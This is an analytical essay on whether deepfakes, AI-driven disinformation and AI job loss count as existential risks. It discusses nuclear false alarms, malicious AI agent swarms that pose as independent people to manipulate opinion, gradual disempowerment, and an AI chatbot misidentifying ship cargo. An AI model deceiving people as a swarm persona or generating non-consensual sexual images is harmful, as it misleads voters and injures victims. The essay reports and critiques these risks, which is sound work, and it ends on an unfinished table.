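If cheap deepfakes raise the chance of a video about an innocent minister to 5%, the same calculation gives about 31%. Even a voter who isn't fooled loses something, because a genuine video is now weaker evidence. The video is still useful, though, since it triples the voter's confidence.

Regina Rini's "Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop" (2020) describes how deepfakes could also make testimony, meaning what people tell each other, less reliable. Sometimes a recording settles a dispute about what somebody said. More often nobody consults one, but people take more care to tell the truth because they know a recording may exist. If recordings lose their authority, Rini argues, people have less reason to be honest, even about events that nobody filmed.

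Joshua Habgood-Coote, in "Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse" (2023), thinks these fears about deepfakes rest on a misunderstanding of how trust in images has always worked. People have manipulated photographs since the nineteenth century, but social practices still allowed viewers to trust photographs. Viewers knew who had taken or published a picture, and forgers risked their reputations. He also objects to treating deepfakes as mainly a technical problem for detection software to solve.

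His point changes the numbers in the bribery example, because the 5% applies to an anonymous clip. If the video comes from a newspaper that checks its footage, the chance of the paper publishing such a video of an innocent minister may still be 0.1%, and the voter can still be 96% confident. Courts, elections and quarantines also existed before cameras, so a society can make collective decisions without trustworthy recordings.

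This seems a good answer to the claim that deepfakes alone will destroy public knowledge. It is less reassuring about epistemic security, because it relies on people continuing to trust the newspaper. E-International Relations cites studies suggesting that deepfakes are not necessarily more misleading than ordinary false news, but also early evidence that awareness of deepfakes lowers trust in genuine reports.

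### A false alarm of war

A fake could do far more damage if it deceived a leader who had nuclear weapons and only minutes to decide:

1. During a crisis, someone fabricates evidence that a nuclear power is attacking or about to attack.
2. The fake reaches the other side's leader, or gets into the reports that the leader relies on.
3. The leader believes it before anyone can disprove it.
4. The leader launches nuclear weapons and the other side retaliates.
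5. The war and the famine that follows cause extinction or permanent collapse.

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) argues that American nuclear warning systems are not ready for deepfakes. Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report on the essay, explains that the law does not require a US president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike. American and Russian forces are both ready to launch once they detect incoming missiles, so their leaders would have only minutes to decide whether an attack was real. AI systems that interpret early-warning data could also "hallucinate" an attack that isn't there, even if nobody had made a fake.

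In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, the analyst Herb Lin argues that fakes can do harm earlier in a crisis by influencing officials' first assessments, overloading analysts and shortening the time for decisions. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence, autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war* considers a third party that causes two nuclear powers to fight by manipulating what they believe.

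Disinformation can also serve as a pretext. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Polina Sinovets's account of October 2022, when Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance. The aim was to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river. On this account, Putin knew the claim was false, so the danger did not depend on deceiving whoever would order the strike.

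Some evidence suggests that military staff can fall for false information. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* reports that in a NATO exercise in late 2025, experienced planners ordered an attack on a fictional region because of one fabricated news video, although they had accurate reports that contradicted it. The account comes from Reality Defender, which made the fakes and sells deepfake detection, so it had an interest in a dramatic result.

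A real case from spring 2026 involved no deliberate fakery. During the war with Iran, an American military analyst asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts linked to a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which relays reporting by CNN, says armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and stopped. One source said the report "almost started a war". The case suggests that the most dangerous falsehoods may be those that look routine. Officers might have doubted a sensational video from social media, but this error arrived in the same format as their ordinary intelligence.

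Launching nuclear weapons is a much bigger step than boarding a ship, and leaders would probably want more evidence than a video or a single report before taking it. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, responded in 1983 when his warning system falsely showed five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands, and he refused to report an attack. A deepfake would have to withstand the same kind of reasoning, as well as comparison with radar and satellite data that the forger doesn't control. But Petrov said that nobody would have contradicted him if he had passed on the alarm.

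AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points to a US law that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and to a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch. It argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that a machine will launch by itself, but it doesn't rule out a false alarm, because a fake would be meant to deceive the human in the loop.

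If the war did cause extinction, the loss would be permanent. However, Ord thinks some people would probably survive even a full-scale nuclear war, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war in the next century at about one in a thousand. If false information accounted for a tenth of that risk, a share invented for illustration, it would contribute about one in ten thousand. The case for protecting nuclear command from fakes hardly depends on this figure, because preventing a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be reason enough, even if the survivors eventually rebuilt everything.

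### Propaganda and permanent dictatorship

Lies could also help a dictatorship take power and keep it. Much of the recent argument about how they could help it take power concerns AI swarms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal in varied ways, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can operate across several platforms. Older bot networks mostly repeated the same messages, which made them easier to detect.

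The paper covers roughly the first three of these steps. The last two are what it would take for the result to be existential.

1. One operator runs thousands of AI personas that look like independent people.
2. Real people mistake the manufactured agreement for public opinion and adjust their own views to it.
3. The swarm spreads doubts about courts, electoral commissions and official statistics until many citizens will accept "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election.
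4. A leader uses the emergency to take lasting control, with AI propaganda and surveillance to prevent any organised opposition.
5. The regime, or an alliance of similar regimes, controls the whole world and never falls.

The harm in the second step goes beyond the particular lies that people believe. Schroeder and colleagues point out that crowds can judge better than experts only if their members judge independently. Suppose that 1,001 people vote on a factual question and each has a 55% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, because most of the errors cancel out. If they all copy one source that is right 55% of the time, each person is as accurate as before, but the majority is also right only 55% of the time.

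Swarms might also influence later AI systems. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them as training data. Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes nuclear weapons why AI regulation can't wait* warns that false stories from one conflict could end up in AI systems and fuel future crises. This could make a lie last longer but is unlikely to make it permanent, since developers can retrain models and historians can consult older records.

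Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. They note that a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that public scepticism and renewed demand for accountable journalism may limit what swarms can do. Platforms also have a commercial reason to intervene if fake accounts drive real users away. Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk is so strict, co-wrote the paper, but it describes a threat to democracy.

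The claim that such a regime would be permanent is the hardest to defend. Dictatorships have ended through lost wars, economic failure, revolts and quarrels over succession. A world regime would have no foreign enemies, and AI surveillance might make revolt much harder, but these advantages come from conquest and policing rather than false information. Propaganda would help the regime last if it left people with no wish to resist, as in Ord's "desired dystopias". But it could also weaken the regime, because rulers who corrupt their country's information may fail to notice a famine or a plot.

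Protecting people from false information could also be dangerous. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticise researchers on existential risk for treating more and more of life as something to secure, including the spread of knowledge. They fear this way of thinking leads to worldwide surveillance and policing. A government able to suppress every dangerous falsehood would have much of the power required to maintain a permanent dictatorship.

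One can take the threat to democracy seriously without accepting that it could lead to an existential catastrophe. In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) doubted that generative AI posed an imminent or even plausible existential threat to humanity, but called its possible consequences for democracy "immediate and severe".

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Each argument so far has followed one chain of events, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks that looking at risks separately can hide the danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, typically one brought about by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually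 weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local problems |
| Spread | Reaches almost every part of society quickly | Moves through particular groups of connected systems |
| Development | Accelerates with nothing to stop it | Builds up, with some recoveries, until a trigger |
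| Kasirzadeh's remedy | Central control, as for nuclear weapons | Many monitoring bodies that share data |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It runs as follows:

1. By 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
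2. Other problems have grown at the same time. Hackers exploit household devices, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and democracies as well as dictatorships practise mass surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.
4. Markets crash and riots break out. The distrust that years of fakes have created makes it harder to restore order.
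5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse irreversibly.

She explains the scenario with systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect each other. A disturbance in one place spreads through the connections between economic, political and military systems. It can grow as it spreads, as when the failure of one power station overloads others. Feedback can also make it stronger. For example, a government's surveillance provokes resistance, and the government responds with more surveillance. Once the whole system passes a critical threshold, even a small shock can cause a sudden change, much as glass under increasing pressure shatters.

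False information makes recovery harder in this scenario, but it does not start the blackout or kill many people directly. With more trust, the same cyberattack might have caused only a month of severe disruption. This is the most plausible part of the argument because it gives deepfakes a specific role without claiming that they could end civilisation alone. Another slow route to catastrophe is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as machines replace their labour, and it does not require false beliefs.

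Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or permanent collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Her scenario includes engineered pathogens and large wars, either of which might make the collapse permanent, but that claim needs a separate argument. She also mentions a weaker version, accumulative catastrophic risk, which fits the scenario better because it doesn't require the collapse to be permanent.

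The hypothesis does expose a problem in the definitions. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Suppose that ten disruptions each take 8 points from a future worth 100. Each falls far below a 50% threshold on the expected-value test, but together they leave only 20 points. It would be odd to say that humanity had lost most of its future without an existential catastrophe. The sensible solution is to count the whole series as one event, in which case no single disruption, and certainly no single deepfake, is an existential catastrophe.

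### If everything contributes a little

A critic could reply that this makes the idea too broad to be useful. Bad schools, expensive housing and rude politicians all weaken trust a little, so they would contribute to existential risk too. Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications and that her scenario includes only those with the potential for significant systemic impact. However, she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so we can't yet use her account to decide which risks to leave out.

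Ord's formula is useful because it measures the size of a factor's contribution, but contributions can overlap. Suppose there is a one-percentage-point risk of a catastrophic war that can happen only if there is both a diplomatic crisis and a false report. Preventing all such crises would eliminate the risk, and so would catching every false report, so each factor contributes one point even though the total risk is also one point. With ten necessary conditions, the contributions would add up to ten points while the total risk stayed at one. A long list of contributors is therefore not evidence that the total risk is large.

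People who call false information a risk factor need to say which step it makes more likely, and roughly by how much, for the claim to be useful. For false reports in nuclear command, the step is clear, and officials can add checks at that point. Confusion about the dangers of advanced AI also has a clear place in the argument, but nobody knows how large its effect is. The explicit fakes that Harris mentioned in London can ruin a woman's life without making any of these steps noticeably more likely.

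## Whether AI job loss is an existential matter

People who call AI's effect on jobs existential usually use the word loosely, to mean that a trade, a union or a way of earning a living may disappear. Mass unemployment would not normally be existential in the strict sense, because societies can recover from it. But some AI researchers argue that if machines replace nearly all human labour, people could permanently lose their influence over the world, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

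### What might disappear along with the jobs

In January 2026 Sean Astin, the actor who leads the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, went to the CES technology fair in Las Vegas to see what AI products could do. TechRadar's *‘This is an unbelievable moment in the course of human history’* (2026) quotes him as saying that increasingly realistic ones "really pose an existential threat to our organization or even, an uncertain threat". He meant a threat to the union, which has about 160,000 members, and he softened the claim in the same sentence. In an earlier SAG-AFTRA statement welcoming a Senate roadmap on AI, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, instead called AI tools "an existential threat to our livelihood and art", though he also saw an opportunity in them. Astin thinks people will keep wanting to act whatever the technology does, so the art could survive even if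 performers could no longer make a living from it.

Business executives also use the word "existential". In August 2025 Kate Smaje, who leads AI work at the consulting firm McKinsey, told the Wall Street Journal that AI was "existential for our profession". According to Landymore's *McKinsey Terrified as It Realizes AI Can Do Its Job Perfectly*, she then called it "an existential good for us". Since a good doesn't threaten anyone's survival, she probably meant that AI would determine which consulting firms do well.

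Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's federation of unions, said that unregulated AI poses "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, quoted her in an October 2025 announcement that describes harm to workers in some detail, including algorithmic production quotas and robots that threaten careers. It doesn't explain how humanity might end. Four months later, the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* referred to the "existential risks that AI poses to workers", using the philosophers' term to mean threats to workers' jobs, safety, privacy and rights.

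The federation's president, Liz Shuler, made a similar case without the word "existential." Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports her April 2026 speech at the National Press Club, where she cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7% of American workers within ten years. Calling AI the "single biggest threat" to working people ranks it against other dangers they face. Listeners can dispute that ranking without first having to work out what would cease to exist, as they would if she had called the threat existential.

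In June 2025, Senator Chris Murphy's press office introduced an essay of his with a warning about "existential risks" to America's economy and collective well-being. In the essay itself, as Axios (2025) reports, Murphy attributed similar language to his opponents in the AI industry, who say that losing the AI race to China would be "an existential threat to our safety". Supporters and opponents of regulation could therefore both call their fears existential.

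Bernie Sanders was more careful with the term in a Senate speech of 25 February 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). He spent much of it on mass job loss and asked how people without an income would feed their families. He also said that work gives people purpose and connects them to each other, so job loss threatened a whole society in which people live by working. But he used "existential threat" only for the possibility that superintelligent AI escapes human control, which he called a threat to "the human race".

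In RTÉ's *US labour unions fight to contain AI disruption* (June 2025), Aaron Novik, an organiser with a union of Amazon workers, says that withholding their labour is one of the few tools workers have to improve their lives. If AI takes that power away, he says, "It's a real existential issue". A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Novik was talking about warehouses, but the same reasoning could apply to whole countries, and this is how job loss might become existential in the strict sense.

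### Why mass unemployment is not enough

In 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. The Great Depression ruined many lives, but employment recovered within about a decade. An unemployment crisis caused by AI could be deeper and last longer, but it would still have to be more or less permanent to pass the strict test.

Under Hilary Greaves's definition, an existential catastrophe means losing at least 50% of the future's value. To use invented numbers, suppose humanity can expect 10,000 good years, and automation makes life half as good for everyone for the next 50. Two generations would suffer terribly, but the loss would equal 25 good years, or 0.25% of the future's value. The same yearly harm would reach the 50% threshold only if it lasted all 10,000 years.

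Mass unemployment could also be a risk factor. Desperate people might support a dictator or a war, and automation is one of the pressures in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. But unrest can also force governments to change course. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Shuler told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 to expect "a revolution" if companies used AI to replace workers and left them with nowhere to go. She meant this as a warning to the rich, but it is also a reason to expect that mass unemployment would not be permanent, if a revolution could still succeed.

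### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that one day it might not. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, on their account, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that economies and governments can't function without people. Nobody has ever seen a society where that second reason was missing, so it is easy to overlook. The argument runs as follows:

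1. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. This gives ordinary people influence, even under a dictatorship.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles. Companies and countries that insist on keeping humans in charge fall behind those that don't.
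3. Less of the economy's income goes to workers, so people have less to spend. Companies have less reason to make what people want, and strikes lose their force.
4. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits, and automated police and armies protect them. They have less to gain from educating or pleasing their citizens and less to fear from angering them.
5. Whoever has gained economic power uses it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to undo.
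6. People can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them. In the worst case they can't even feed themselves, and there is no way back.

The second step is the claim that AI differs from earlier machines, which left harder tasks for the workers whose old tasks they automated. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. If AI can do the harder tasks as well, there may be no work left for people to move to. Kulveit and colleagues think the shift could begin early, because people have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect a machine to have soon.

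The third step would reverse an old pattern. Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A customer can buy coffee because thousands of people earn money growing, shipping and serving it, and because the customer earns money too. If people had little to sell, they couldn't spend much, and the economy could grow while producing less and less for them.

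There is some historical evidence for the fourth step. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" when its government lives on revenue from something like oil and depends less on taxing its people. Such governments tend to be less accountable, since they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan needed an educated workforce, and Kulveit and colleagues see their investment in education as a substantial reason why both countries became democracies about two generations later. These cases fit the argument, but they are few, and none of them shows what happens when a government needs almost nobody, because even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers.

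People as a whole could lose control through this process even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because each company and government would be responding to its own incentives. The process also doesn't require a final shock like the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, thanks to investments or a basic income, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. Most of the economy might eventually consist of machines building computing infrastructure for purposes no human cares about. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to survive in a wealthy world because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment could be nearly free while people couldn't afford food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway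 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this outcome as a flowchart from capable AI to its widespread use, the loss of paid work, and finally people who can't afford basic necessities.

Absolute disempowerment would clearly be an existential catastrophe if it were worldwide and permanent. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify. Kulveit and colleagues count it as "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Whether that loss is large enough to be existential depends on one's values, as it does for a world where people are permanently and comfortably deceived.

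Another possible outcome, between human control and machine control, is that a few owners of AI systems keep their power and everyone else loses theirs. Humans would still be in charge in a sense, but for most people the result might be much like a world dictatorship.

Estimates of these risks are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote one of the highest, from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control to advanced AI and go extinct as a result.

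### Sharing the money and keeping the vote

The obvious reply is that a government could redistribute the gains by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. The income could be generous, since the economy would be producing more than ever. The payments would prevent destitution for as long as they continued.

Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that raised 80% of its revenue from people's work would soon be in trouble if they went on strike or emigrated. If it raised only 5% that way and the rest from AI companies, it would lose little revenue if they did. Its citizens would depend on it for food and rent, which would give it power over them, and they would have little economic leverage in return.

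Giving everyone shares in AI companies might avoid this, because dividends, unlike benefits, don't depend on a minister's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues are doubtful, citing the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment, since few aristocrats went hungry. Courts would also have to keep enforcing the shareholders' property rights, so shareholders would still depend on whoever controls the state.

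Another reply is that political rights don't depend on work. Most pensioners have no job, yet they vote, and in many democracies politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway was a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are already in place, which is a reason for people to strengthen their rights before AI takes over much of the work.

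These examples weaken the claim that people who produce nothing will be ignored, but they don't refute it, because pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and those workers expect to grow old. Norway still taxes wages and employs human police. The hard case is a government that could ignore an election result without being hurt by any strike, mutiny or tax revolt. The right to vote would then depend entirely on whether those in power were willing to respect it.

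The other main doubt is whether the loss would be permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's work, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. A process that takes decades leaves time for wars, chip shortages or a change of government to stop it. People would also have time to notice, and in the early stages they would still hold every public office and most of the money, and could use both to limit what AI is allowed to do.

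Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why they might not. Growing prosperity could hide the shift. Countries that held back would lose ground to those that didn't, so each would wait for the others. Later, AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they began, which would rule out the revolution that Shuler predicted. Countries have sometimes solved problems of this kind, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. But substitutes for those chemicals were fairly cheap, whereas a country that gave up AI labour might lose much of its wealth.

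Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or by taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan in 2025 is worrying, but it is weak evidence that nobody will find one in the decades the process might take. They make a good case that people could lose much of their influence if AI replaced their labour, but a much less complete case that people could never regain it, which the strict sense of "existential" requires.

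### The labour market in late 2026

So far AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The total is less than 2% of the roughly 12 million workers in the ten-year estimate that Shuler cited. Goldman also estimates that data centre construction employs 319,000 more people than past trends would predict, but those jobs are unlikely to go to people such as laid-off copywriters.

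The count of 208,000 depends on what companies say. The sociologist Juliet Schor, quoted by MeriTalk (2025), suspects that AI may be a "fairly socially acceptable reason" for layoffs that would have happened anyway. Jensen Huang has called it "lazy" of chief executives to blame AI, according to the Financial Express, though he has an interest in saying so because he heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on. The newspaper also describes a study of 21,559 American firms in which those that spent the most on AI were also hiring the most. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because a growing firm is likely to spend more on both software and staff.

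The count may also be too low, since it leaves out people whom companies never hired, such as graduates who can't find a first job. In his February speech, Sanders cited a Stanford study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service.

National figures are little help in judging most of the claims unions make. Astin thinks voice-over work is in particular danger, but so few people do it that the whole trade could vanish without changing the unemployment rate. Goldman sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Finding out whether AI is existential for one of these occupations would require tracking its employment and pay over several years. The 4.0% unemployment rate is more relevant to Sanders's worry about a society in which people live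 by working. That society plainly still exists, though the rate leaves out people who have given up looking for a job.

The same figures are almost no evidence for or against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse only later, before machines can do everything. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore compatible with their argument, but doesn't support it, because someone who thought AI was an ordinary technology would also have expected low unemployment.

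Workers' share of national income would be a better indicator, since the third step implies that it will fall. In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy. In the most extreme, as In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports, workers' share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030 and nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job. In the mildest, AI adds about as much to growth as the internet did. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and they come from a company whose investors are hoping for something closer to the extreme one. Even in the extreme scenario, workers would still receive almost half of all income, and employers and governments would still need them. But a fall that large within a few years would be the first substantial evidence that the process had started.

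Many economists and AI executives think the labour market could change far more than it has so far. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released "We Must Act Now", an 88-word statement reprinted in the Financial Express. Its more than 200 signatories include the Nobel laureates Joseph Stiglitz, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, along with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar. The statement says that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It mentions large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity.

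Like the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, it is short enough for people with different views to sign and avoids the word "existential", but it doesn't mention extinction, as that one does. It is evidence of what well-informed people fear, not of what has happened to jobs. The signatories want governments and companies to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". Employers and governments still need workers whom AI complements, so if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a policy meant to protect jobs would also protect people's influence over their future.

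## What deepfakes and false information have done so far

Deepfakes have done their clearest harm to individual people, most of them women. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of which were pornography made without the subject's consent. Many of the videos showed the same few celebrities, so the count doesn't show how many people were victims. For a study published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and about 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. The true figure could be higher, because some victims may not know that the images exist.

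Such images have since become much easier to make. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear and of people who don't exist, so the number of victims was smaller.

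In February 2025, Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, died by suicide after blackmailers threatened to share an AI-generated nude image of him. A threat of this kind can be literally existential for an individual.

Fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate people whom their victims trust. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the finance director and several colleagues were all fakes. Overall figures for deepfake fraud are poor. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) relays a claim by the identity-checking company Veriff that deepfake fraud attempts against businesses rose by 300% in a year. Another security firm, Doppel, found that only 8% of people in a test realised an AI agent was calling them. Both companies sell protection against such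 fraud, and neither figure measures how many people lost money. If attempts were rare to begin with, they may still be a small share of all fraud after quadrupling, and people who don't notice that a caller is a machine won't necessarily send it money.

Fakes can also misrepresent people after their deaths. Immigration agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in early 2026. According to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*, social media users then spread fabricated arrest records for Good and an AI-made picture of Pretti on his knees with a pistol at his head. News organisations and at least one US lawmaker shared the picture. Pretti had been shot, but the picture misrepresented how it happened.

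### Elections up to 2025

The best-known political deepfake of 2024 was a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to skip the Democratic primary. A New Orleans street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the main false stories in the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and federal hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

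Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, looked at all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world that year. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report finding no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. One video in the collection turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

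People also used simpler methods to deceive, including crude edits that researchers call "cheap fakes". For example, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content in a News Literacy Project collection from the 2024 US election, and more than 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh.

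These comparisons are good evidence that AI was not the main source of political falsehood in 2024. They are weaker evidence about what AI could do in bulk, because a few hundred dollars per fake becomes expensive when someone wants 100,000 of them. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part is getting people to see a falsehood and believe it, and that AI does little to lower the cost of doing so. Databases like WIRED's also over-represent the fakes that journalists notice. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an archive that researchers built with political consultants, partly to find out what happens in local races that the national media ignore.

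*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), published before these elections, made the fullest case against alarm. It argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". False stories were already plentiful and free, yet most people read few of them. Those who read many tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they can already find as much as they want. If demand is the limit, producing more false stories will have little effect. Better-made ones would not have much effect either, since most people would never see them, and the same tools also help honest journalists. Because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of falsehoods 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance toward falsehoods.

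They based this mainly on wealthy democracies with many competing news sources, and said the effects might be worse elsewhere. They also set aside the possibility that chatbots would form relationships with people and then mislead them, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023.

After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that events had supported the argument. They point out that voters are hard to sway by any means. One review of 49 field experiments on American campaigning estimated that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on voters' choices in general elections. When researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

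*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. It reports that consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because they wanted to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If that is right, people with little to fear from either, such as an anonymous operator in another country, may not show the same restraint.

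Slovakia's September 2023 election is often cited in debates about deepfakes. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost by about five percentage points. Nobody knows how many votes it lost because of the recording, and voters had many other reasons for their choice, including the war in neighbouring Ukraine.

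Days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a deepfake video imitated a news bulletin by the national broadcaster and showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly denounced the video, Meta removed it from Facebook, and she won with 63% of first-preference votes. Polls had already given her a large lead, so her win is little evidence of what the same video could do in a close race.

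Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election in December 2024, after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in earlier polls, won the first round. Declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting him in a coordinated way, and payments to TikTok users, although he had declared no campaign spending. The court mentioned the opaque use of digital technology and artificial intelligence, but it based its decision on manipulation of voters, unequal treatment of candidates and undeclared funding, not on any fake recording. Some people nonetheless cite Romania as the country where deepfakes overturned an election. A campaign like the one on TikTok can mislead people about a candidate's popularity even if every video it promotes is genuine.

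### The 2026 US midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising, published a running count of advertisements that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI:

| Date of count | AI ads found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
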